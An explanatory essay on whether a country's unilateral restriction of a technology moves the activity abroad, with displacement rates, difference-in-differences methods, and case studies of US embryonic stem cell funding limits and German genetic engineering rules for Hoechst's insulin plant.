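# When one country restricts a civilian technology: does the activity move abroad?

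## What displacement abroad means and how it is measured

Governments sometimes restrict a civilian technology that other countries continue to develop. The United States limited federal money for research on embryonic stem cells from 2001 to 2009, Germany closed its nuclear power stations, and China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Such a restriction is unilateral, meaning that one country, or one bloc such as the EU, adopts it without a matching commitment from others. The question is whether it reduces the activity worldwide or only moves it elsewhere. Economists have studied this question mostly for greenhouse gas emissions, and much of their vocabulary also applies to research and industry. People who debate whether one country should slow its development of artificial intelligence disagree about the same question.

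*Displacement* is a rise in the restricted activity abroad that would not have happened without the restriction at home. It is hard to measure mainly because one has to estimate how much activity would have occurred abroad without the restriction.

### Kinds of restriction, and what can move

Restrictions differ in how much they prevent. A limit on public funding, such as the American stem cell rule, leaves the research legal, and scientists can continue if a foundation, a company or a state government pays. A ban on use or production makes the activity illegal, though often only part of it. A country that forbids its farmers to grow a crop, for example, may still import it. A phase-out closes existing plants, as Germany's nuclear exit did, but their customers still want the product and may buy it from abroad. Withdrawing a subsidy forbids nothing. When the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic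 airliner in 1971, the manufacturer was free to continue with its own money. A project that depends on government funding moves abroad only if another government funds it.

What moves abroad also varies. Researchers can emigrate, firms can relocate, and production can shift between factories in different countries while the people and firms stay where they are. Emissions move with production, but in proportion to how dirty the new site is. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, an issue brief from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, separates leakage of carbon from leakage of production or investment because we can infer little about carbon from a shift in output unless we know the carbon intensity of the factories in both countries.

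Jobs can also move abroad without the people who hold them. Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied American multinationals whose applications for H-1B visas, the US permit for skilled foreign workers, were refused. The firms hired more people at their foreign affiliates, particularly in China, India and Canada, and the effect was largest for research-intensive jobs. A count of firms leaving the United States would not include these jobs.

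### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the rise in the activity abroad divided by the fall at home. It generalises a measure from climate policy called carbon leakage. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that adopt climate policies, divided by the reduction inside them.

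Suppose that a restriction cuts activity at home by 100 units. If activity abroad rises by 30 as a result, the displacement rate is 30% and the world does 70 units less. If activity abroad instead falls by 20, the rate is minus 20% and the world does 120 units less. In general:

worldwide reduction = fall at home × (1 − displacement rate)

| Change at home | Change abroad | Displacement rate | Change worldwide |
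|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | +130 | 130% | +30 |
| −100 | +100 | 100% | 0 |
| −100 | +30 | 30% | −70 |
| −100 | 0 | 0% | −100 |
| −100 | −20 | −20% | −120 |

A policy can therefore still succeed when the displacement rate is positive. In a similar example from Resources for the Future, a 100-ton cut in emissions that causes a 95-ton rise elsewhere will hardly appeal to policymakers, but if the rise is only 20 or 30 tons, the environmental gain is still significant. People tend to overlook this distinction in public debate because they can mistake evidence that *some* activity moved for evidence that all of it did.

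Displacement rates can exceed 100%. If all 100 units of a factory's output move to foreign plants that emit 1.3 times as much per unit, the displacement rate is 100% for production and 130% for emissions, so any rate should be quoted with the quantity it measures. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) describes some bans on bitcoin mining as cases of this kind, in which the move raised total emissions.

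A displacement rate also needs a clear denominator, which is the fall in activity at home. Glennon estimates that the average multinational hired 0.4 employees abroad for every rejected visa, and the most globalised firms hired 0.9. These figures are displacement rates of 40% and 90% only if each rejection reduced US employment by one job. If firms hired Americans for some of these jobs instead, US employment fell by less than one job per rejection, and the true rates were higher.

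Activity can move to other countries by two routes. In the first, which Fowlie and Reguant call the trade channel in *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*, the restriction raises costs at home and producers elsewhere take over the business. The second runs through prices. When a large country burns less coal, the world price of coal falls and buyers elsewhere burn more of it, although no firm has relocated. Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, built a small mathematical model of each route and found that the price model better matched 17 simulations from the published literature. Those simulations are themselves models, so the result shows what drives economists' calculations, which may not be what drives displacement in practice. Still, it is a reason not to treat relocated factories as the whole of displacement.

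### Why the rate can be negative

Gerlagh and Kuik show how a restriction at home could lower emissions abroad. When a country makes carbon-based energy more expensive, its firms look for ways to use less. Some switch to equipment already on the market. Others develop new energy-saving methods, which firms abroad copy and then need less energy for the same output. Economists call such a flow of knowledge a spillover. It lowers foreign emissions, while cheaper fuel raises them, and the sign of the leakage rate depends on which effect is larger.

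The key parameter in the model is γ (gamma), the share of firms' substitution away from carbon energy that comes from new technology. In one example, carbon energy makes up a tenth of the value of production and fuel suppliers respond fairly strongly to price. Leakage is negative in that case if γ exceeds 0.28. If fuel supply hardly responds to price, the threshold rises to 5.56, so leakage cannot become negative, because a share cannot exceed 1. Producers who will sell the same amount of fuel at almost any price find other customers. In a much larger simulation of the world economy under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the leakage rate was about 14% without spillovers and turned negative for values of γ between 0.2 and 0.3. The journal version, *Spill or leak?* (2014), also concludes that moderate spillovers are enough to make leakage negative.

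Gerlagh and Kuik assume that the new technology spills over freely, and they vary γ without estimating it from data. They therefore show only that a negative rate is possible under conditions that are not outlandish. The mechanism also requires the restriction to produce a substitute that foreigners want to use, which is plausible for energy saving but much less so for a ban on a line of research, for example.

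Restricting research can also affect activity abroad through the loss of knowledge. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examined government-funded research and development (R&D) in 26 industries across the OECD countries over 23 years. Because governments may put money into industries that are already doing well, the study relied on swings in defence spending, which mostly have political and military causes. A 10% increase in government-funded R&D led private firms in the same industry and country to raise their own R&D by 5% to 6%. It also raised private R&D in the same industry abroad. For example, more public funding for chemicals research in the United States led to more private chemicals research in Germany.

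The result suggests that a country that cuts public research may slow its rivals as well as itself. This is an inference, because Moretti and colleagues frame their findings around increases. A cut may not simply reverse the effect of an increase, since foreign governments may recruit the scientists it releases. But the result does undermine the assumption that foreign laboratories are ready to fill any gap, because some of them were working from what the restricted laboratories published.

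Foreign governments can also copy the restriction. UN-REDD, the UN programme on deforestation, notes in its glossary entry *Leakage* that leakage can be "positive" when people outside a forest project adopt its good practices. A country that restricts first and persuades others to follow produces a negative displacement rate through political influence alone.

### Counterfactuals and difference-in-differences

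The evidence that reaches the public is usually a count of departures. In October, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported for the Associated Press on American scientists who had taken posts in Finland and elsewhere, in *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts*. Physics PhDs who graduated in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years, and more than half of American states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes. But according to the article, there is "no way to quantify the overall change".

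Even with complete records, a count of departing scientists would be an imperfect measure of displacement. Some scientists emigrate every year, and a count does not separate them from those who left because of the cuts. It also leaves out people who moved the other way. Nor does it show whether a colleague at home took over the abandoned project, or whether the newcomer in Helsinki got a post that a Finn would otherwise have filled, in which case research in Finland grew by less than one scientist. Surveys of intentions are imperfect too, because people who say they will leave often stay. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) asked 916 young biomedical scientists in early 2025 about their plans. The share likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled feeling that way six months before. That is a large change, but it depends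 on memories of past feelings, which are unreliable.

All of this evidence lacks a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. Formal definitions of leakage require one. A glossary from the IPCC's Working Group III defines leakage as only the emissions of unconstrained countries "above their baseline levels", and Fowlie and Reguant count only the foreign increase caused by the domestic rule. Resources for the Future adds that production often shifts for reasons unrelated to policy, such as growing demand in another region.

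Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to construct it. The commonest tool is *difference-in-differences*, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". The researcher takes the change in a restricted field and subtracts the change over the same years in a similar field that nobody restricted:

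effect = (restricted field after − before) − (comparison field after − before)

Raw publication counts can mislead, as an invented example shows. Before a funding limit, scientists at home publish 200 papers a year in the restricted field and scientists abroad publish 300. A few years later, they publish 220 and 450, so output has risen in both places. Suppose that papers in a similar, unrestricted field grew by 40% both at home and abroad over the same period. Without the limit, we would then expect 280 papers at home and 420 abroad. The limit therefore reduced output at home by 60 papers a year and raised it abroad by 30, which is a displacement rate of 50%.

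The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the two fields would have grown at the same pace without the restriction. Researchers can check whether they did so beforehand, but that doesn't prove they would have continued to. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the restriction, which is hard to ensure when activity may have moved abroad. Comparing the restricting country with one that did not restrict can overstate the loss, because displaced papers add to the second country's growth. In the example, the restricted field grew by 10% at home and 50% abroad, so this comparison puts the loss at 40% of the original 200 papers, or 80, when the real loss was 60.

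Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, works out this bias in general and gives a real example. Two teams evaluated Empowerment Zones, an American programme of business incentives in poor neighbourhoods. One team compared the zones with distant neighbourhoods and found that the programme reduced poverty. The other compared them with neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Butts suggests that the benefits may have spilled over the boundary and helped the nearby comparison group too. He proposes excluding places close enough to be affected from the comparison group, but this works only if the effects are local. When a large country restricts something that trades on a world market, every other country may be affected.

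This is why the better studies of research restrictions compare fields as well as countries. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, applied difference-in-differences to the American funding limits. A closely related field is likely to share the same trend, but scientists can switch into it when their own field loses money, which distorts the comparison. Switching is less of a problem with a remote field, but its trend is less likely to match. When no single comparison group is suitable, researchers can combine several into a "synthetic control", as *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* does for California.

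Econometricians have also found a fault in the standard version of the method when policies start at different dates in different places. It can give some effects a negative weight, so a set of positive effects could in principle produce a negative estimate. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-run 1,430 such estimates from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The sign changed in 12% to 15% of comparisons, partly because of statistical noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 2.4% or less. Most of the older results therefore hold up after correcting for this fault, but Hull did not test whether the trends were parallel in the first place.

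The size of an estimate is less reliable than its direction. Fowlie, Reguant and a third economist estimated how imports and exports respond to energy costs in close to 200 plausible ways. The signs of the estimates were stable, but their sizes varied a good deal. This variation may help explain why evidence on carbon leakage is mixed, though *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) notes that firm-level studies of the EU's carbon market have found little leakage.

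### Local and global harm

Whether a given displacement rate is good or bad depends on which harm the restriction was meant to prevent. Local harms, such as dust, noise, polluted water and danger to people living near a plant, occur where the activity takes place, while global harms, such as those from greenhouse gases, affect everyone wherever it takes place.

*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) documents a local harm that moved from the United States to Mexico. After the United States adopted a new air-quality standard for lead in 2009, airborne lead dropped sharply near the affected plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, Mexican recycling plants increased production, and birth outcomes worsened within two miles of those plants compared with areas slightly farther away.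 The standard protected families living beside the American plants, and would have done so even at a displacement rate of 100%. Part of that protection came from shifting harm to Mexican families, which is a serious objection to the policy but does not mean that it failed to protect Americans.

When the harm is global, however, the restricting country benefits only from the worldwide reduction in the activity. At a displacement rate of 100%, it has given up the industry and is as exposed to the harm as before. At 30%, it still gets most of what it wanted. Some restrictions have a motive that fits neither case. For example, voters may object to their own taxes paying for research that destroys embryos, and a funding limit meets that objection whatever laboratories abroad do.

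The displacement rate suits harms that grow with each additional ton or barrel. It is less useful when one success anywhere is enough to cause the harm, as when a single laboratory releases an engineered organism that spreads by itself. A restriction might remove 70% of the world's work on such an organism without changing the eventual outcome. Its benefit would then be the delay, measured by how much later the remaining laboratories succeed.

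## US limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, 2001–2009

A stem cell can divide to make more stem cells and can also produce specialised cells, such as blood, muscle or nerve cells. Stem cells from adult tissue normally produce only that tissue's cell types, but those from an embryo a few days old can become any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Embryonic stem cells keep dividing in a dish, and the descendants of one embryo's cells form a *line* that laboratories can freeze, share and use for years. Creating a line, which scientists call deriving it, destroys the embryo, but later work with the line destroys no more embryos. The American policy of 2001 was based on this distinction.

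James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin derived the first human embryonic stem cell lines in 1998. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress passed in 1995, bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. As Furman and colleagues recount, the health department's general counsel concluded in 1999 that cells already taken from an embryo are not themselves embryos, so the government could fund research on them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited proposals in August 2000 and planned to review them in March 2001. George W. Bush became president before the review, and his administration put the proposals on hold.

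Under a compromise that Bush announced on 9 August 2001, scientists could use federal money to study embryonic stem cell lines that already existed on that day, but not to derive new lines or study lines derived later. An existing line qualified only if it came from an embryo no longer needed for fertility treatment, and if the donors had given informed consent without financial inducement. The policy did not limit work funded by companies, charities or state governments, but a laboratory that also received federal money had to keep that work physically separate from its federally funded research.

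Federally funded researchers had few usable lines. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) cites a count of 78 approved lines, of which 21 were fit for research and only four were used much. Most of the approved lines were also contaminated by the mouse cells on which laboratories grew them, which made them unsuitable for treating patients. President Obama lifted the cut-off date in March 2009, and NIH approved the first new lines that December. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment stayed in force, so federal money still could not pay for deriving a line.

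The 2001 policy was not clearly a restriction. NIH had made no grants for human embryonic stem cell research before it, and under it federal spending on the field reached about $24 million in 2005 and $88 million in 2008. Scientists saw the policy as a restriction because they compared it with what the Clinton administration had led them to expect. The relevant comparison is therefore with a more generous programme that never started.

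### How much research the United States lost

Many American scientists feared that the country would fall behind. Three studies have since tested this with publication records, all using RNA interference, a method of silencing individual genes, as a comparison field. Like human embryonic stem cell research, RNA interference was an American breakthrough of 1998, but it caused no political controversy, and its techniques were so different that scientists could not easily switch between the two fields. Furman and colleagues counted papers that cited earlier discoveries. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers about human embryonic stem cells and calculated each country's share. Moon and Cho did the same but sorted the papers by subject.

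| Study | Papers counted | Comparison | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | Papers up to 2007 citing 16 core articles on human embryonic stem cells | Papers citing 51 core articles on RNA interference | 59% below expectation in 2002–2003, 29% below in 2004–2007 |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Papers on other stem cells and on RNA interference | 34% of papers, against 29% and 34% in the comparison fields |
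| Moon and Cho | 993 papers on human embryonic stem cells, 1998–2008 | 2,553 papers on RNA interference | Overall share rose, but share of papers on deriving lines fell from 25% to 14% in 2002–2005 |

Furman and colleagues took their core articles from a survey of the field that NIH had published in June 2001, two months before the policy. For each year, they counted the papers that cited these articles, separating those with an American corresponding author from the rest. They then used difference-in-differences to estimate how far the number of American papers on embryonic stem cells fell behind the number of foreign ones, beyond any similar lag in RNA interference. Overall, they estimated a shortfall of 35% to 40%. The gap was widest in 2003, when American output, relative to output abroad, was 40% of the expected level. It then narrowed, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

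These figures measure American output relative to foreign output, so they do not by themselves measure how much research the United States lost. Suppose that without the policy American and foreign laboratories would each have published 100 papers. If American output falls by 41% to 59 papers and foreign output stays at 100, American output has dropped by 41% relative to foreign output and no research has moved abroad. If American output instead falls by 26% to 74 papers and the other 26 are all published abroad, foreign output rises to 126 and the relative drop is again about 41%.

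The timing also fits poorly with the policy as the cause. American output was already 51% below expectation in 2001, but Bush did not announce the policy until August of that year, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. No laboratory had lost a federal grant by then, because there had been no federal grants for this research. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which may have discouraged scientists from starting projects. They also accept that something else may have changed in 2001. One possibility is that the few foreign groups with the necessary skills were expanding quickly from a small base.

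When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison group instead of RNA interference, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch between the two fields. But a switch away from human embryonic cells would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger, so it doesn't explain why the shortfall looked smaller. The policy may also have discouraged research on other stem cells, since many laboratories combined several kinds. Or other countries may have been investing in stem cells of every kind regardless of US policy, in which case the 35% to 40% estimate overstates the policy's effect.

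Vakili and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Between 1999 and 2010, American scientists contributed 34% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, followed by the United Kingdom with 8%. If the policy had held Americans back, one would expect their share of papers to be larger in fields without such limits, but it was not.

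The two studies disagree partly because they cover different years. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even if American scientists had published nothing in those years, their twelve-year share would hardly have changed. An earlier study by Owen-Smith and McCormick, which used a keyword search but covered papers only up to 2004, did find a falling American share. Vakili and colleagues also include papers from after the policy ended.

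But the years covered cannot explain everything, because Furman and colleagues still find a shortfall of 29% in 2004–2007, when the field was no longer tiny. Moon and Cho report a suggestion by Löser and colleagues that the answer depends on what one counts as embryonic stem cell research. American performance appears to decline if one counts papers that cite Thomson's 1998 article, but holds up if one counts papers that derive or use human lines. A paper on mouse cells may cite Thomson without using human cells. Furman and colleagues argue that almost any real follow-on work would have to cite at least one of the core articles. This is plausible for the early years, but their method misses research that starts from new and unconnected ideas. For measuring displacement, papers that derive or use human lines are closer to the activity the policy restricted.

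A weakness of the share method is that it compares levels, whereas Furman and colleagues compare changes. An American laboratory made the founding discovery, and without the policy the country might have had well over 34% of the field. Little early data is available to check this. Moon and Cho found that the American share of embryonic stem cell papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, while the American share of RNA interference papers fell from 47% to 34%. The 22% is based on only 14 American papers, so the comparison is weak evidence that American embryonic stem cell research did well under the policy.

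The evidence suggests that American research suffered a real setback for about three years, when the whole field was small, and then recovered completely or nearly so. Even Furman and colleagues, who found the largest loss, call the long-term robustness of American research the biggest surprise in their results.

### The loss in deriving new lines

The policy restricted some kinds of embryonic stem cell research more than others. Scientists could use federal money to study how cells from the approved lines turn into nerve or heart tissue, but not to create new lines. Moon and Cho therefore sorted papers in the field into those on creating lines, on differentiation (how the cells specialise) and on medical uses.

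The results closely match the terms of the policy. In the four years after the announcement, the US share of derivation papers fell from 25% to 14%, while its share of differentiation papers rose from 25% to 32%. Over the same period, the share of derivation papers rose by about 17 percentage points each for China and the United Kingdom, and by eight for South Korea. In 2006–2008 the US share recovered to 27% and the other three countries' shares fell.

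This is the strongest sign of displacement in the stem cell case, but it rests on very few papers. American scientists published five papers on derivation in 2002–2005, and at their earlier share they would have published about nine. That earlier share is based on only two papers. Moon and Cho identified papers in this category with a few search terms, such as "in vitro fertilization" and "nuclear transfer techniques", which will have missed some relevant papers and included some irrelevant ones. Shares are also a poor measure of displacement, because when the American share falls, other countries' shares rise even if their output stays the same.

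The number of papers may understate what the United States gave up. A single good cell line can supply other laboratories for years, so the laboratory that derives it influences far more research than its own paper. Americans with federal grants also could not use the new foreign lines, so they missed the benefit of work done elsewhere.

### What went abroad

Research could move abroad without anyone emigrating, because an American scientist could have a foreign partner's laboratory do the part that federal money could not support. Furman and colleagues found that papers written only by Americans fell much further below expectation than papers with both American and foreign authors, which were significantly below it only in 2001. The choice of partners is also consistent with scientists seeking more permissive rules. Vakili and colleagues classified countries as flexible or constrained and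 found that, in embryonic stem cell research, Americans worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields.

Moon and Cho go further and suggest that the policy drove Americans to collaborate abroad. They note that 70% of American papers on derivation had a foreign co-author, compared with 23% of those on RNA interference. But their own table shows that Americans were already collaborating abroad before the policy could have had much effect. In 1998–2001, 10 of the 14 American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, a higher proportion than in any later period. The field began in a few laboratories in Wisconsin, Israel, Australia, Singapore and Britain whose researchers knew one another, and Thomson had worked with Israeli colleagues for years. The policy probably affected whom Americans worked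 with, and may have kept some partnerships going that would otherwise have lapsed.

Vakili and colleagues credited a paper with co-authors in several countries to each of those countries, so a project that moved its most controversial step to Israel still counted as American. Nearly 30% of American papers in their data had a foreign co-author. Some of the laboratory work could therefore have moved abroad even though they found that the United States kept its share.

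Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for embryonic stem cell research in the hope of gaining an advantage. Vakili and colleagues quote a doctoral thesis by Dominique McMahon, who interviewed people working in regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. Several of them thought that American reluctance had given their countries an opportunity. If governments acted on that belief, the American policy increased research abroad even though no American project moved. But interviewees may exaggerate the role of strategy after the fact, and China and South Korea were expanding their science in general. According to Furman and colleagues, the foreign programmes were small even compared with the limited funding available in the United States.

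Furman and colleagues' statistical model gives no clear sign that foreign laboratories did more embryonic stem cell research after 2001 than they would have done anyway. Besides the American shortfall, the model estimates how research in the field changed relative to RNA interference, and this change was not statistically significant. Furman and colleagues describe the estimate as worldwide, but because a separate term captures the American deviation, it in effect measures the trend abroad. With only 16 core articles, the model could easily miss a moderate increase, and no study has estimated a displacement rate for this policy.

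Vakili and colleagues did find a large geographical shift, but it mostly did not involve the United States. The constrained countries, among them Germany, Japan, France and Italy, produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of those on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference. The flexible countries produced 54% of the embryonic papers, compared with 43% and 37% in the other fields. Laws in the constrained countries typically made some of the research illegal, so scientists there could not do it even with private money. The comparison is rough because countries changed their laws during the period, but the study gave each country a single label throughout. Still, this labelling is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 to 17 percentage points, which suggests that legal bans reduced national research far more than the American funding limit did.

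Few scientists seem to have emigrated, although a 2006 survey by the policy scholar Aaron Levine found that some had received job offers from abroad. Author addresses in MEDLINE, the American database of biomedical papers, show where scientists moved between 1998 and 2008. Among those who changed city, scientists working on human embryonic stem cells were somewhat more likely than other life scientists to go abroad in 2003, but the difference was not statistically significant and soon disappeared. After 2005 they were, if anything, less likely than others to leave the country. The numbers are small enough that the data could have missed a modest exodus, but not a large one.

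### What stayed: universities, states and companies

Scientists could stay mainly because other American funders replaced much of the missing federal money. Private money came first and went to a few institutions. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it from donors by 2006. The institute kept its embryonic work separate from anything with federal support, and several professors ran two laboratories. Furman and colleagues found that output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about 33% on average but recovered almost completely after 2003. At other American institutions it fell by about 46% and recovered only in part. A university without rich donors could neither replace the grants nor afford duplicate laboratories. The policy therefore shifted research toward the leading universities, and this shift probably lasted longer than the fall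 in the total amount of American research.

State governments followed with larger sums. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. That averages $300 million a year, more than ten times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, although California's programme also covered other types of stem cell. New Jersey, Massachusetts, Connecticut, Illinois and others adopted smaller programmes. By 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, the states together were providing $250 million for embryonic stem cell research.

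The American recovery that Furman and colleagues measured began in 2004, before any state had funded research projects. New Jersey became the first to do so in December 2005, and lawsuits held up California's Proposition 71 grants until 2006. Donors and foreign collaborators more likely started the recovery, though state money may have sustained it. Publications in the states that funded the research early pulled away from those in other states only in about 2007. The early funders already had strong research universities, so part of their lead might have appeared without the programmes.

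Proposition 71 seems to have attracted scientists to California. Based on MEDLINE addresses, about 5% of the embryonic stem cell scientists who changed city in 2003 went to California. This rose to about 12% in 2006, then fell to around 7%. Scientists in California also became less likely to leave the state. Moves to California rose as moves abroad declined, which is consistent with some scientists going there instead of emigrating. California produced 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells, and Massachusetts 12%. Much of the displacement caused by the federal policy therefore took place within the United States.

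Companies are harder to follow because they publish less. Geron continued to pay for Thomson's work, and GlaxoSmithKline gave the Harvard institute a five-year, $25 million grant. Furman and colleagues judge that private funding, including philanthropy, roughly matched public funding after 2001, though they stress that nobody has precise figures. Levine argued that some scientists had moved into the private sector, where they had less reason to publish. If so, counts of papers overstate the American decline because they miss unpublished research that continued in companies.

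### Reprogrammed cells as a substitute

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that they had turned ordinary adult mouse cells back into cells much like embryonic ones, and laboratories did the same with human cells the following year. Researchers can make these *induced pluripotent stem cells* from a patient's own skin or blood without destroying an embryo, which avoids the objection behind the American policy.

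Reprogrammed cells are the kind of substitute that could make a displacement rate negative, because laboratories abroad can use them too. But their link to the American policy is weak. Researchers in Japan, which Vakili and colleagues list among the constrained countries, discovered how to make them, and the hope of better treatments would have been reason enough to look for a method. Limits on embryonic research, in Japan or elsewhere, may have made the search more attractive, but none of the three publication studies tests this.

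Research has since shifted toward the substitute, reprogrammed cells, without any new restriction on embryonic ones. In a notice to researchers, NIH (2026) reported that its support for research on human embryonic stem cells had been roughly flat since 2019, while its support for research on reprogrammed cells had grown steadily. Fewer laboratories were submitting new embryonic lines for approval, and the agency approved the last one in December 2023. By then, American scientists could use 503 embryonic lines with federal money, including more than 200 with disease-linked mutations, so a shortage of permitted lines is unlikely to explain the change.

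Reprogrammed cells have not entirely replaced embryonic ones. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) says reprogrammed cells cannot fully match embryonic cells' ability to renew themselves and form every type of tissue, and it still calls embryonic lines the "gold standard" for that ability. Companies and hospitals are also running late-stage trials of treatments made from embryonic lines, including for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Researchers who have spent years developing a treatment from one line cannot simply switch to another kind of cell.

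### The 2026 pause

The federal government tightened its rules again in January 2026. On 22 January NIH (2026) stopped funding research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions, and HHS, NIH's parent department, applied the rule to all its own grants and contracts. Fetal tissue comes from a later stage of development than embryonic stem cells, and laboratories use it for different purposes. The next day NIH paused its review of new embryonic stem cell lines and asked the public whether newer methods could replace them. Federally funded scientists can still use the 503 approved lines.

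Officials presented the pause as modernisation. In NIH's announcement (2026), Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, spoke of moving on from practices that were becoming obsolete. Most scientific organisations objected. In *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*, Randolph (2026) reported that FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, had asked NIH to lift the pause. By contrast, the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomed the review in its *Public Comment* (2026) and urged NIH to stop funding embryonic stem cell research.

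ISSCR also argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", since Dickey-Wicker already bars federal funding for deriving lines (Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*). This is probably too strong, because a laboratory has less reason to derive a line if federally funded scientists, the largest group of potential users, may not work with it. However, private and foreign laboratories remain free to continue.

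The pause is much milder than the 2001 policy. Scientists then had 21 usable lines and no substitute, and they expected the most important discoveries to come from lines that did not yet exist. In 2026 they had hundreds of lines and an alternative that many already preferred, and NIH had not approved a new line for more than two years. Unless NIH also restricts the existing lines, the pause gives scientists little reason to move abroad. The consultation closed on 24 April 2026. NIH's registry page still listed the pause in June, and the agency does not appear to have published a decision since, though one may have attracted little notice.

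## German genetic engineering rules of the 1980s and the drug industry

In the 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism into another, a technique known as genetic engineering. One of its first commercial products was insulin. People with diabetes had relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, but bacteria carrying the human gene could make human insulin. The American company Eli Lilly was selling it by the early 1980s. The German chemical and drug company Hoechst planned to make it in Frankfurt but did not start production there until the late 1990s. In the meantime German companies opened laboratories in the United States, and many German politicians concluded that regulation had driven them abroad.

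### The insulin plant in Frankfurt

Germany had safety guidelines for genetic engineering from 1978, but they bound only publicly funded research. Industry promised to follow them voluntarily, as von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt (2023) recount in *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, a history drawn from the archives of Germany's main organisation for basic research. No law specifically covered factories that used engineered organisms, so when Hoechst applied in the mid-1980s for permission for a plant to make insulin with engineered bacteria, the authorities handled it under general industrial law. The plant had three stages: growing the bacteria, extracting an insulin precursor from them, and turning the precursor into insulin.

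Opponents feared that the bacteria would escape, and some compared genetic engineering with Nazi eugenics. The Green Party joined the state government of Hesse, which includes Frankfurt, in 1985 and temporarily blocked Hoechst's building permits, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011). The state later approved the second stage, then ordered a delay after several hundred citizens protested, The Scientist reported in *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*. The licensing offices had little expertise of their own, and a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, criticised them for deferring to an advisory committee whose legal powers were undefined.

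In November 1989 an administrative court in Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building a plant that would use genetic technology. The court held that such plants "may not be constructed and operated" until parliament specifically allowed the technology (Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing*). Companies can normally do what no law forbids, provided they get the usual permits, but the court reversed that presumption. The ruling therefore banned production in Germany without a vote by any legislature.

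The ban was short. A parliamentary commission had called for a law in January 1987, and the cabinet had approved a draft four months before the ruling. The Bundestag passed the Genetic Engineering Act on 29 March 1990, and it became law that June. For Hoechst, the Act supplied the permission that the court had found missing, though people often remember it as the restriction. It also set deadlines for the authorities' decisions. Research laboratories in the lowest of four safety classes only had to notify the authorities, while those in the higher classes needed a permit. Commercial users faced stricter procedures.

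University scientists complained more than industry did, mainly about forms and waiting times for work that the Act treated as harmless. Parliament loosened the Act in December 1993. Among other changes, the amendment limited opponents of field trials to written objections, without a public discussion. Von Schwerin and colleagues note that the Max Planck Society, which had lobbied hard for the amendment, still considered the improvements minor. Germany had limited room to loosen the Act further, because European directives of 1990 were in some respects stricter than German law.

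Hoechst received approval to build and operate the plant in June 1994, more than two years after applying under the new rules, and the cost had reached $66.8 million (The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994)). Production began several years later, at about 450 kg a year. The process took well over a decade, but the court's ban accounts for less than a year of it. Local politics and litigation account for much of the time before 1990, but they cannot explain the years between the permit and the start of production.

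### German laboratories in the United States

Hoechst had arranged to fund genetic research in the United States long before the court ruling. In May 1981 (date from the Harvard Crimson's *In Brief*, 1981), it agreed to pay for a new department of molecular biology at Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston. According to the MGH summary of the agreement, operating funds were about $50 million over ten years, with buildings and equipment extra. The department was to grow from about 50 people to 100. Hoechst could not direct the research, but it could license any patents that resulted and send up to four people to train there. Al Gore, then a congressman, objected that a foreign company would profit from publicly funded science, which the hospital denied.

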